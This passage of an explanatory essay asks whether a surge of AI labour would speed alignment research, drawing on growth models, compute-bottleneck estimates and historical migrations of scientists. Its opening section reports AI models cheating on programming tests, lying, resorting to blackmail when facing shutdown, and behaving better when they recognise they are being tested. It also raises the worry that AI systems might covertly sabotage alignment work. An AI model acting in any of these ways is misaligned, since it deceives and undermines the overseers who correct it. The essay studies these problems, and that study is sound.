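# Whether a sudden increase in AI research labour would accelerate alignment research

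## What the question is and what alignment research consists of

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to tell whether they do. It belongs to a small field. About 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2018, and about 600 did by 2025, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* Most of the money and effort in AI goes to capabilities research, which tries to build systems that can do more.

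AI developers hope to make up the difference with AI labour. Large numbers of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, would do much of the work of making later systems safe. Whether this can succeed depends partly on how much a sudden increase in labour speeds up a field, and partly on what alignment researchers' work involves. One project gives a fair idea of that work.

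### One project, from question to conclusion

The project took place at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Jan Leike, who leads its alignment team, describes the work in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) and credits his colleague Jon Kutasov with most of it.

Reinforcement learning is a method in which a model attempts tasks many times and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score. Developers were using far more of it than before, and some researchers feared that it would produce agents that acquire goals of their own and deceive people about them. By early 2025 there were bad signs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most of the new models resorted to blackmail when researchers staged a scenario in which people were about to shut them down. Researchers call such conduct agentic misalignment, and it raised the question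 of whether further training could remove it.

Nobody can measure a model's alignment directly, so researchers use an alignment proxy, a measure that stands in for it. Anthropic's main proxy is automated auditing. A researcher gives an auditing agent a scenario, such as one in which the model faces imminent shutdown unless it harms someone. The agent acts out the scenario and tries to get the model to misbehave, and a separate model then judges the transcript. Leike considers this measure very imperfect but the best available.

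The team then produced training material, which consisted of examples of good conduct for the model to imitate, prompts for reinforcement learning, and synthetic data for the reward model, which assigns the scores. Agentic misalignment dropped to practically zero beginning with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and remained at that level when Leike wrote in January 2026.

That number needed interpreting, because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. The team examined the models' internals to estimate how much this "evaluation awareness" mattered. They traced much of it in Claude Opus 4.5 to one training dataset, which they removed. The finished model recognised tests less often and also misbehaved less, whereas it would be expected to misbehave more if its good behaviour had depended on recognising tests. Leike's best guess is that awareness has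 some effect, but a minor one compared with the real improvement.

The result is encouraging for the models of 2025, though the evidence comes from the company that trained them. It implies rather little about much more capable models. Leike acknowledges this, saying his team is still working "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what present models do. Once people can't, researchers would be trying to raise an audit score that nobody can inspect or fully trust.

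More research labour would clearly have helped with parts of this project, such as writing scenarios, generating training data and reading transcripts. It is much less clear that extra labour would have settled how far the result applies to a model that does not yet exist.

### Three types of work, and two kinds of task

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the research organisation Forethought, sorts the field by what the work is for. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes:

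- **Empirical alignment research**: designing and running experiments that bear on alignment, given some notion of what one is aiming for.
- **Conceptual alignment research**: theoretical or judgement-driven work on what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it.
- **Direct alignment work**: making a particular AI system more aligned, for example by producing training data for it.

He compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering. Anthropic's project involved all three kinds of work. Writing the training examples was direct work, tracing evaluation awareness to a dataset was empirical, and deciding to use an audit score as a proxy for alignment was conceptual.

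That last decision could be classed as either empirical or conceptual. Researchers usually devise their measures while running experiments, and Cotton-Barratt concedes that this is often the hardest part of empirical work. He still counts it as conceptual because he is asking what AI agents could take over. Agents that can do capabilities research will also be able to run alignment experiments and raise an alignment score. Those abilities don't guarantee that they could judge which score is worth raising, and theoretical work offers no verifiable signal of progress that they could learn this from.

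AI systems already do some direct work. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model grades another's answers, and those grades steer the training. Agents could also inspect training data or monitor a system while it learns. But developers might be better at building aligned systems than at measuring how aligned they are. In that case, Cotton-Barratt notes, optimising for the best available measure could produce a worse system than following the training procedure that seems wisest.

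Leike introduced a different distinction in 2024, based on how easily one can tell good work from bad. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, presents it as a spectrum. At one end are crisp tasks, which have clear success criteria, so experts reliably agree on the answer. At the other are fuzzy tasks, which lack such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree about the result. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, they easily recognise a picture of a bus, though it is hard to specify what makes it one. The problem is the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, which Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise tasks.

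Here are five tasks of the sort an alignment team might face, placed on both scales by these definitions.

| Task | Type of work | Crisp or fuzzy |
|---|---|---|
| Write the code that runs a blackmail test on a new model | Empirical | Crisp: the code works or it does not |
| Prove that a method of supervising AI succeeds under stated assumptions | Conceptual | Crisp: others can check the proof |
| Search a batch of training data for examples that would teach deceit | Direct | In between: some cases are plain, others debatable |
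| Explain why a model stopped misbehaving after a change in its training | Empirical, shading into conceptual | Fuzzy: several explanations may fit |
| Judge whether the evidence shows a more capable successor to be safe | Conceptual | Fuzzy and hard to supervise |

On Cotton-Barratt's definition, work can be conceptual without being fuzzy, as the proof in the second row shows. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "conceptual" more narrowly in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He counts mathematics among the normal sciences and reserves "conceptual" for questions that people can settle only by thinking about them, as in philosophy or futurism. He observes that humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement on these questions than on those in the normal sciences.

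Few tasks are entirely crisp. Even an automated search for a model's weaknesses involves choices about which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what happens there, as Bowkis and colleagues point out. Capabilities researchers make similar choices, but they get feedback quickly, because they can train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. The equivalent feedback for alignment would be whether a deployed system does something harmful of its own accord, and no one can safely wait for that.

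Researchers can find crisp measures for fuzzy areas, however. Leike names several areas where they have done so, including auditing, and suggests that elsewhere they could write a scoring guide, optimise against it and revise it until it becomes hard to cheat. But in an April 2026 post on X, he wrote that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate, meaning skill at telling which questions and results are worth pursuing. Someone must also make a fuzzy judgement about whether each new measure tracks what matters.

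### What a labour surge is, and what it might raise

A labour surge is a large increase, within months or a few years, in the amount of research work available to a field. The sixfold rise over seven years that Transformer reports is not a surge, because it comes to about 29 per cent a year, which is fast but ordinary growth. The same rise within one year would be a surge. The definition is based on the amount of work rather than the number of workers, so the many agents now running inside AI companies amount to a surge in alignment research only to the extent that they do alignment research.

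"Accelerating alignment" can mean any of three things: producing more experiments, datasets and papers; improving understanding, so that researchers can explain and predict more than they could before; or improving alignment's position relative to capabilities.

Research output can increase without adding much understanding. If ten audits all rest on the same mistaken assumption about how models behave, the tenth produces another result but teaches researchers nothing new. The blackmail project had an excellent result while it was still unclear whether the fix would work on a stronger model.

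A surge in AI research labour may speed up alignment research without helping it gain on capabilities research, because the same labour can serve either purpose. Cotton-Barratt holds that the abilities an agent needs for empirical alignment research overlap very heavily with those it needs for capabilities research. Suppose a surge makes alignment research five times as fast and capabilities research ten times as fast. Each new generation of models would then arrive in a tenth of the time, preceded by only half as much alignment research as before the surge.

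Researchers often have to use evidence about one of these quantities as a substitute for evidence about another. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) grant that it is hard to measure whether automation speeds progress towards aligned AI, so they measure scores on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and flattery. That is a sensible choice for an experiment, but it answers a narrower question.

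### The plan to use AI labour

The idea of using AI to speed up alignment research predates the AI agents that might do it. In 2019 Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, asked whether AI research assistants were as good a stepping stone to safe AI as they appeared. In 2022 Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that researchers did not have to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. They could aim for an "alignment MVP" (minimal viable product), an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable systems.

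Such a system would not have to be cleverer than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try more things at once. Leike also thought it was easier to recognise a promising idea than to have one, so people could pick the best of a hundred or even a million machine-made proposals. He also recognised the main danger, which is that a system good at alignment research might speed up other machine-learning research more, because day-to-day empirical alignment work is so similar to it.

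Others doubted that AI could help in time. Ought, a research organisation, tried to make the disagreement concrete by collecting tasks that might be used to test the claim. Its *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks* paid between $200 and $2,000 for each contribution.

OpenAI made the idea company policy in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team's goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up that researcher's work and align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then and gave it four years. The team planned to train the automated researcher using other AI systems as evaluators, search its behaviour and internals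 for problems, and check the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the tests caught them.

In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from the same month, Leike spoke of automating 99 to 99.9 per cent of the tasks and so raising research output 100 to 1,000 times. If the tasks take equal time and must all be done, and people still do one in a hundred at their old pace, output can rise at most a hundredfold, however fast the machines are.

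Carlsmith made the fullest argument for the plan in 2025. He wrote that working out how to build superintelligence safely may take an enormous amount of work, and that AI that improves AI may leave little time for human researchers, who are "slow, and scarce", to do it. He also compared the plan with relying on human labour alone. Building an automated alignment researcher is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the researcher and have its help with the remaining work. The automated route might also succeed where human labour alone would fail.

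Carlsmith sets a higher bar than Leike did in 2022. His alignment MVP must safely perform every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He proposes automating empirical research first, because people can check it best, and then using the automated research to develop methods for checking the rest. He thinks failure is quite possible, because people may be unable to evaluate the research, the AI systems may covertly work against it, or developers may not give it enough time and resources.

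OpenAI's Superalignment team collapsed well before its four years were up, Transformer reports. Leike and Carlsmith both now work at Anthropic, which is still pursuing the plan. Leike wrote in January 2026 that Claude was producing almost all of his team's research code and that an automated researcher was "in sight", but he admitted that a good part of a year's work on hard fuzzy tasks had brought little progress. In August Anthropic published the study by Chen and colleagues, in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 reduced ten kinds of measurable misbehaviour in other models. *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) gives much the same reason for continuing as Carlsmith did, which is that AI has begun to build itself and safety research has to keep pace. No one has yet built the researcher that OpenAI described in 2023, if that means a system that can take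 over both the fuzzy and the crisp tasks.

### Is labour what the field lacks?

Those who expect a surge to help a great deal think that a shortage of labour is holding alignment research back. Leike argued in 2022 that alignment teams had more promising ideas and projects than people to pursue them, and that automation would let an organisation turn money and computing power into alignment progress. In 2026 he wrote that decisions requiring taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's time, so automating the engineering alone would let the team do far more. He added that where the models' taste falls short, they could try many things, including some an expert would have skipped, and replicate the most interesting findings until the team trusted them. Chen and colleagues also identify human researcher time as the bottleneck, particularly the slow cycle of proposing a fix, running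 the experiment and checking that the fix holds up elsewhere without damaging the model's other abilities.

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Demitri Africa (2026) argues that the main constraints on alignment research are formalisation and strategic judgement, rather than technical execution, which he accepts AI is rapidly automating. Formalisation means turning a vague concern about alignment into a precise question that someone can work on, and strategic judgement means deciding which lines of research matter. AI can suggest formalisations but cannot yet replace the person who decides whether they capture the right concern, and in March 2026 Africa thought this unlikely to change within 18 months. He expects senior researchers with good taste to become more valuable as execution becomes cheap, and he wants funders to stop paying for implementation capacity.

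A taste-based decision can take an afternoon and still determine whether the following year's experiments are worth running, so Leike's point that such decisions take little time does not refute Africa. The study by Chen and colleagues is more direct evidence against Africa's view, since their agents did no better when they started from experienced researchers' ideas. But those agents were working towards benchmarks that people had already built. To build them, someone had to decide what would count as deception and how to score it, which is the work that Africa says is in short supply.

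## What models of research predict when labour jumps

Leike and Africa disagree about what alignment research is short of, and how much extra labour would help depends on which of them is right. A field that needs other inputs as well as labour speeds up by less than its labour grows. Economists and computer scientists have formulas for how much less, but they devised them for computers, factories and whole economies. People who have applied the formulas to AI have mostly studied capabilities research.

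Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five AI researchers, who were asked to imagine that 30 copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person, did the work of their company. This 900-fold increase in labour would make research go 900 times as fast if labour were the only input and nobody's efforts overlapped. None of the five expected overall progress to speed up by more than about 20 times.

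### Steps that people still do

Amdahl's law describes a computer program of which only part can run faster. Suppose that a share p of the original running time goes s times as fast and the rest goes no faster. Then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The same arithmetic applies to research when AI takes over some steps and people keep the others. Suppose a research cycle takes 100 days, with 60 spent writing code, running experiments and tabulating results, and 40 spent deciding what to test and working out what the results mean. If AI agents do their part 100 times as fast, the 60 days shrink to 0.6 and the cycle takes 40.6 days, so research goes about 2.5 times as fast. If the agents can do 90 of the 100 days' work, the cycle takes 10.9 days and research goes about 9 times as fast. Making the agents faster still would hardly help, since even instantaneous agents would make research only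 2.5 times as fast in the first case and 10 times as fast in the second.

Leike's point that decisions requiring taste take up little of his team's time offers limited reassurance, because that share grows as other work speeds up. If these decisions take one day in 100 and everything else becomes 100 times as fast, the same work takes about two days, half of which goes to the decisions, and the people making them become the main constraint.

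Amdahl's law also assumes that the mix of work stays the same. In practice, a team with cheap experiments and scarce judgement might run 50 experiments where it used to think hard and choose three. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for this by treating research as a large set of tasks that can partly make up for one another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, says how easily they do so. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and its labour is unlimited, research capacity grows, for σ below 1, by a factor of at most:

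(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0, the tasks can't substitute for one another at all, and the formula gives Amdahl's ceiling. Tadepalli's main value for σ is 0.61, which raises the ceiling for 60 per cent automation from 2.5 to about 10. That value comes from a model of economy-wide automation built by Epoch AI, a research organisation, not from measurements of research teams. Tadepalli therefore considers values from 0 to 0.83, and at 0.83 the ceiling passes 200. The predicted limit for the same degree of automation thus varies almost a hundredfold, because nobody has established σ precisely.

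The share left to people should also shrink as AI improves. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the AI completes half the time. From the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60 per cent of the work that still needed people. The 40 days of human work in the example would fall to 16 after one doubling and to about 6 after two. Amdahl's ceiling would rise from 2.5 to about 6 and then to nearly 16. In the METR data that Tadepalli uses, the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

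This is a strong reason to expect the human share to matter less over time, but the estimate treats length as the only thing that makes a task hard. A model that finishes week-long programming jobs may still fail at the short, taste-based decisions that Africa has in mind. Alignment research probably contains more such decisions than capabilities research does. If so, its human share will fall more slowly than METR's figures suggest.

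Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to help most with the parts of research whose results are easy to check. In their model, this can produce a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates while the easy components improve and then stalls unless AI begins to help with the hard ones. If alignment research behaves similarly, a year of rapid progress on tasks with easily checked results would be weak evidence about progress the following year.

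### Many researchers at once

Even if AI could do every step, 900 researchers would not achieve 900 times as much in a month as one researcher, because they would repeat one another's experiments and spend time keeping up with one another's results. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that extra workers might "just create more work for each other", as programmers do when they all have to review one another's code.

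Growth economists represent this parallelisation penalty with an exponent. In the model that most of them start from, which the economist Charles Jones developed in the 1990s:

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is research labour, A is the stock of knowledge, δ is a constant, and β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows. The exponent λ sets the penalty and normally lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 there is no penalty, and 900 times the labour produces 900 times the progress. At λ = 0.5 it produces 30 times as much, and at λ = 0.3 only about 8 times.

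Published work gives little help in choosing among these values, because historical data mostly reveal only the ratio λ/β, the long-run return to research. When a field's labour and knowledge have both grown steadily, this ratio equals the growth rate of knowledge divided by that of labour. Tadepalli lists estimates of it for AI software, including 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models, but doesn't estimate λ separately, because the data don't allow it. Under steady growth, a ratio of 1 is equally consistent with λ and β both being 1 and with both being 0.5. After a 900-fold jump in labour, however, progress would at first be 900 times as fast in the first case and 30 times as fast in the second.

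Even the ratio is estimated from poor measurements. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) used the number of published papers as one stand-in for research effort, which misses ideas from neighbouring fields. They also had to assume that software had improved at a constant rate. They add that Jones's model was meant for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. There is also a more general reason to distrust any figure for λ. According to *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, a post on the forum LessWrong, there is no clean way to measure a stock of ideas, and economists' indirect methods produce many conflicting estimates.

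The formula probably overstates how much a very sudden surge would help. For any λ above zero, it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill find this implausible, because experiments take time to finish and some innovations may have to come one after another. They describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the present state of the software limits how much extra research it can benefit from at once. This model avoids the implausible result, but its parameters are even harder to estimate.

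### Computing power as a second input

Experiments in machine learning need computing power, which an influx of researchers does not bring with it. To represent this, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [γK^r + (1 − γ)L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

F is effective research effort, K is computing power for experiments, L is labour, and γ is the weight on computing power. σ measures how easily labour can replace computing power. When σ is below 1, neither input can fully replace the other, so a fixed amount of computing power caps F however much labour is added. When σ is above 1, labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ), which has no ceiling but still gives labour diminishing returns.

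With equal weights and no increase in computing power, the results are:

| Elasticity (σ) | Gain from 900-fold labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | just under 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.7 | about 4.5-fold | about 5-fold |
| 0.83 | about 10-fold | about 32-fold |
| 1 | 30-fold | none |
| 2.58 | about 300-fold | none |

Whitfill and Wu also apply a parallelisation penalty by raising the whole of F to the power λ. With an elasticity of 1 and λ = 0.5, the 30-fold gain in effort becomes about a 5.5-fold gain in progress. Ho and Whitfill guess that computing power takes about two-thirds of research spending at AI companies. Giving computing power that weight reduces the 30-fold gain to about 10-fold, before any parallelisation penalty.

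Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024. If companies buy much more computing power per employee when it becomes cheaper relative to wages, the two inputs must replace each other fairly easily. The 27 yearly observations gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would make computing power a weak constraint.

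As models grow, informative experiments may have to grow with them, so researchers may run short of experiments near the size of the newest models. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing power, the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

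Both estimates use the same history. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought more of it per employee, which suggests that it can substitute for labour. But models grew so fast that the price of a single near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that research depends on having both.

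We can't tell from the data which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was a third of training computing at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, which could badly distort the second estimate. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took about 90 per cent of research computing and final training runs took 10 per cent. They call the earlier findings on substitution inconclusive.

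Others have borrowed figures from manufacturing, where one estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is 0.7. Tom Davidson argues against this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists usually estimate the elasticity where the ratio of labour to capital has changed by a factor of about two, so applying it to a change of several hundredfold stretches it far beyond the evidence. AI researchers can also run the same experiment at a smaller scale, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. Finally, the number of near-frontier experiments that the world's chips could support has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. If such experiments were the constraint, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did.

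He guesses that r lies between −0.2 and 0, which means an elasticity between 0.83 and 1 and a gain of 10- to 30-fold in the table. His argument about past experiments seems the best, since it uses the record of AI research itself. But he offers the piece as a rough note, and he bases his view that the ceiling can't be as low as 10 on thinking through what abundant labour could do and talking to AI researchers.

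Computing power isn't always the limit in practice. In *RECLAIM* (2026), four AI agents tried to reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers. For the most demanding papers, they had an allowance based on 96 hours of a high-end Nvidia chip. They used 6.2 per cent of it and succeeded once in 48 attempts. More chips would not have made the failed attempts succeed, and more copies of the same agents probably would not have either. A surge of labour helps only if the labour is good enough for the task, and none of these formulas guarantees that it is.

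### Work that has to happen in order

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that alignment may run short of time even with many more researchers. In his toy model, aligning a highly capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Nine hundred of them can be split into five-year pieces that different people work on at the same time. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces, and adding people to one of these doesn't finish it sooner. The work therefore takes at least 25 years, however many researchers join.

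Soares thinks studying the behaviour of present models is fairly easy to divide, since many people can make observations at once. He thinks theory is much harder to divide, because someone may have to spend years rebuilding a field's concepts, as Einstein did for general relativity. He also infers from the history of mathematics and physics that a field sometimes needs a new generation, trained well enough on the old concepts to understand the problem but young enough to replace those concepts. If alignment needs several such generations, adding many researchers five years before the deadline will not be enough.

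The numbers are illustrative, though he considers 25 years optimistic. More importantly, the history concerns human beings, who all think at roughly the same speed, whereas AI labour could be faster as well as more plentiful. "Nine hundred times the labour" could therefore mean 900 copies working at human speed or fewer copies working faster. At 30 times human speed, 25 years of uninterrupted thought would take ten months, but 900 copies working at human speed would still need the full 25 years.

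The parallelisation penalty also depends on whether the extra labour comes from more copies or faster ones. If 30 copies did every part of research 30 times as fast, the penalty would apply only to the number of copies. At λ = 0.5, progress would be 30 × 30^0.5, or about 164 times as fast, compared with 30 times as fast for 900 copies at ordinary speed. Better researchers could matter as much as faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much progress would speed up if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Their median guess was sixfold.

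But thinking faster doesn't speed up experiments. If half of those 25 years were spent waiting for results, thinking 30 times as fast would shorten the other half to five months, and the work would still take almost 13 years. So the reply to Soares works best for pure theory, which is also where he expects the longest chains of thought. It doesn't settle whether an AI system that reasoned for the equivalent of 25 years would arrive at better concepts or merely elaborate the ones it started with.

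### What five AI researchers expected

In March 2024, Forethought interviewed researchers who were current or former employees of leading AI companies, using a scenario that made them weigh most of these limits together. In the scenario, AI could do all of a company's work, so no steps were left for people. Computing power for experiments kept growing at its recent rate, and there was enough additional computing power to run all the AI copies.

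Forethought summarises the researchers' answers as progress 2 to 20 times as fast as before. The most cautious researcher expected ten years of progress to take four or five years, and the most optimistic expected 60 years of progress in three. The researchers also disagreed about whether the speed-up would shrink or grow. One expected progress to be ten times as fast over the first three years' worth but only about three times as fast over ten years' worth. Another expected it to be three times as fast at first and five to ten times as fast over ten years' worth.

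All the limits can be treated as a single exponent on labour, just as λ represents the penalty for working in parallel. That exponent is about 0.1 if 900 times the labour doubles progress, and about 0.44 if it increases progress 20-fold. Even the most optimistic answer therefore implies an exponent slightly below the 0.5 that would apply if λ were 0.5 and computing power imposed no limit.

Most of the researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said their field already had a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power. They disagreed most about how far AI could work around this constraint. One thought running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible would speed up experimental work by 5 per cent, and another thought it would speed it up tenfold. But some methods work only at scale. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback,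 in which people's ratings steer a model's training, improves large language models but might have done nothing for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019.

These are guesses by five people from the interviewers' professional networks, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who already expect rapid progress. The interviews also predate AI agents that can do much research independently. The guesses are still a useful check on the formulas, because people who knew the work well, and had no obvious reason to play down AI, expected a gain of at most about 2 per cent of the increase in labour.

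### How the numbers might differ for alignment

None of these estimates comes from alignment research, perhaps partly because the usual method needs a measure of output. Capabilities researchers can use the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that this has fallen each year to a third of the previous year's level. For alignment research, there are rough counts of researchers but no agreed measure of progress.

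Of the limits on alignment research, the weight on computing power probably varies most from one kind of work to another. Many alignment experiments involve prompting a model or fine-tuning a small one (training it a little further on selected examples). Forethought's researchers said that the time needed to write the code accounts for most of the cost of small experiments, and one described fine-tuning as limited more by talent than by computing power. Suppose that computing power has a weight of one-tenth in such work. Even with an elasticity of only 0.5, 900 times the labour would then make the work almost ten times as productive, whereas equal weights gave less than a doubling.

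Testing the newest and largest models is the opposite case. If computing power has a weight of nine-tenths, the same jump in labour raises output by about 11 per cent. Researchers can work on smaller models and extrapolate, but those models may lack some of what they want to study. For instance, a model too weak to recognise a test shows no evaluation awareness. Researchers also cannot test a successor model until it has been trained, however much labour they have.

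Conceptual work needs almost no computing power for experiments, so computing power hardly limits it. The more serious limits are the steps left to people and the need for long chains of thought. If people must still do 40 per cent of the work because nobody trusts the agents' judgement, conceptual research can go at most 2.5 times as fast, however many agents take part.

The weights also depend on what a field already has. Extra labour helps a team a great deal if it has idle chips and too few people, but only a little if its researchers are already waiting for chips. Alignment research is a small field, which suggests that labour may be scarcer there than in capabilities research, but that depends on how much computing power companies give it.

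Suppose, for illustration, that an alignment programme splits its time equally between small experiments, conceptual work and tests on frontier models, and needs all three. If a surge in labour makes them 10, 2.5 and 1.1 times as fast respectively, the whole programme becomes only about twice as fast. Frontier tests then take up almost two-thirds of the remaining time, because the extra labour barely sped them up. If the team could learn the same things from smaller models, it would avoid most of that delay, so research into which results carry over from small models to large ones might be an especially good use of the first additional labour.

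It would not be hard to start collecting better numbers. For AI research in general, Cunningham and colleagues suggest experiments that give teams random amounts of labour and computing power. A much cheaper option they suggest is a survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Leaders of alignment teams could answer the same questions separately for each kind of alignment work.

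## What happened when research fields suddenly gained people or money

A few historical events can serve as rough substitutes for the experiments that Cunningham and colleagues suggest. Political collapses, wars and votes in Congress have occasionally given a research field far more people or money than expected. Because events outside the field determined the timing, economists can compare the parts of the field that gained most with similar parts that gained little. Most of these surges were tiny compared with the 900-fold jump that Forethought's interviewees considered, but they provide measurements of what happened to research output, which anyone using the formulas has to assume.

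### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

From the late 1930s, Soviet mathematicians published almost entirely in Soviet journals and in Russian, and the authorities opened their letters to colleagues abroad. Cut off from the West, they came to specialise in different fields from Western mathematicians. In the late 1980s they wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every one by Americans, but only 0.06 on statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, just over 1,000 of them emigrated. The 336 who settled in the United States joined about 29,400 active mathematicians there.

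Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, used this migration to measure how newcomers affect the output of people already in a field. They scored American mathematicians by how closely the topics of their earlier papers matched those of Soviet mathematics, then compared how the output of high and low scorers changed after 1992. The comparison group was Americans in fields that the Soviets had neglected. Few émigrés competed with them, and they had little use for the new ideas, since only 5 per cent of the references in the ten most American-dominated fields were to papers in Soviet-dominated ones.

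An American whose topics perfectly matched the Soviet ones would have published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose topics were unrelated. Over the 17 years to 2008, that adds up to 2.2 papers, about a third of the 6.8 that the average American published. The typical loss was much smaller, because hardly anyone's topics matched that closely. On a scale where a perfect match scores 1, American doctoral advisers averaged 0.09.

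Borjas and Doran also projected what each American would have published between 1992 and 1999, judging by careers before the émigrés came. These are the projected and actual numbers of papers per year:

| Group | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed quarter of Americans | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Least exposed quarter | 901 | 1,253 |
| All Americans | 9,482 | 8,875 |
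| Americans and émigrés together | 9,482 | 9,245 |

The gap in the last row is within the margin of error, so there is no sign that total output changed. If the émigrés' 371 papers a year had been added to the number Americans were expected to write, the total would have been about 600 papers higher than it was. A second calculation, running to 2008, gives slightly more papers and citations than expected, but neither increase is statistically significant. The totals are weaker evidence than the comparison between groups of Americans, because the expected figures project earlier career patterns across a decade in which other things also changed.

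The most likely reason for the displacement is that mathematics had a nearly fixed number of research jobs. Departments that grant PhDs employed 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, and the best departments shrank. Some Americans moved to weaker institutions, where they probably had to teach more, and others left research. Journal space and readers' time were also limited.

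The émigrés brought valuable ideas. The share of American citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, found a Soviet colleague who could help him with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Cognitive Mobility*, found that Americans nonetheless moved out of the Soviet specialities, and that new mathematicians avoided them for two decades. Those who switched fields took longer to produce their next paper. The most able and experienced mathematicians were less likely to leave, perhaps because they gained most from the new ideas.

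Direct collaboration seems to have mattered. In *Which Peers Matter?*, Borjas and Doran studied the mathematicians who stayed behind in the former Soviet Union. They found strong competition among people working in the same field, but benefits where high-quality researchers worked directly with others.

New knowledge also led mathematicians to work in larger teams. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013; revised version published 2016) compared subfields of theoretical mathematics where the Soviets had been strong with those where they had been weak, excluding papers with Soviet authors. The average number of authors on a paper rose from 1.34 to 1.78 in the strong subfields and from 1.26 to 1.55 in the weak ones. After adjusting for other differences, the paper put the extra growth in the strong subfields at 8 per cent.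 The same thing happened in Japanese journals, and Japan took in very few émigrés, so competition for jobs is unlikely to be the explanation. Agrawal and colleagues think that people who have more to learn must specialise more narrowly, and then need collaborators who know the rest. If so, part of the labour in any surge goes into learning what the rest of it produces.

The émigrés raised the number of mathematicians in the country by only 1.1 per cent, though their earlier output equalled 3.4 per cent of what Americans had produced. If this extra skilled labour left output unchanged, the exponent on labour was about zero, a harsher parallelisation penalty than in any of the formulas. But the cause was a shortage of jobs and journal space, so the same penalty need not apply to a field that can expand.

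### German Jewish chemists and American patents

American chemistry was able to expand when émigré chemists arrived from Germany and Austria. In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of civil servants who were not "of Aryan descent", including university professors. By 1941, 93 of the 535 chemists who taught at German and Austrian universities had lost their posts, and 26 of those went on to work in the United States.

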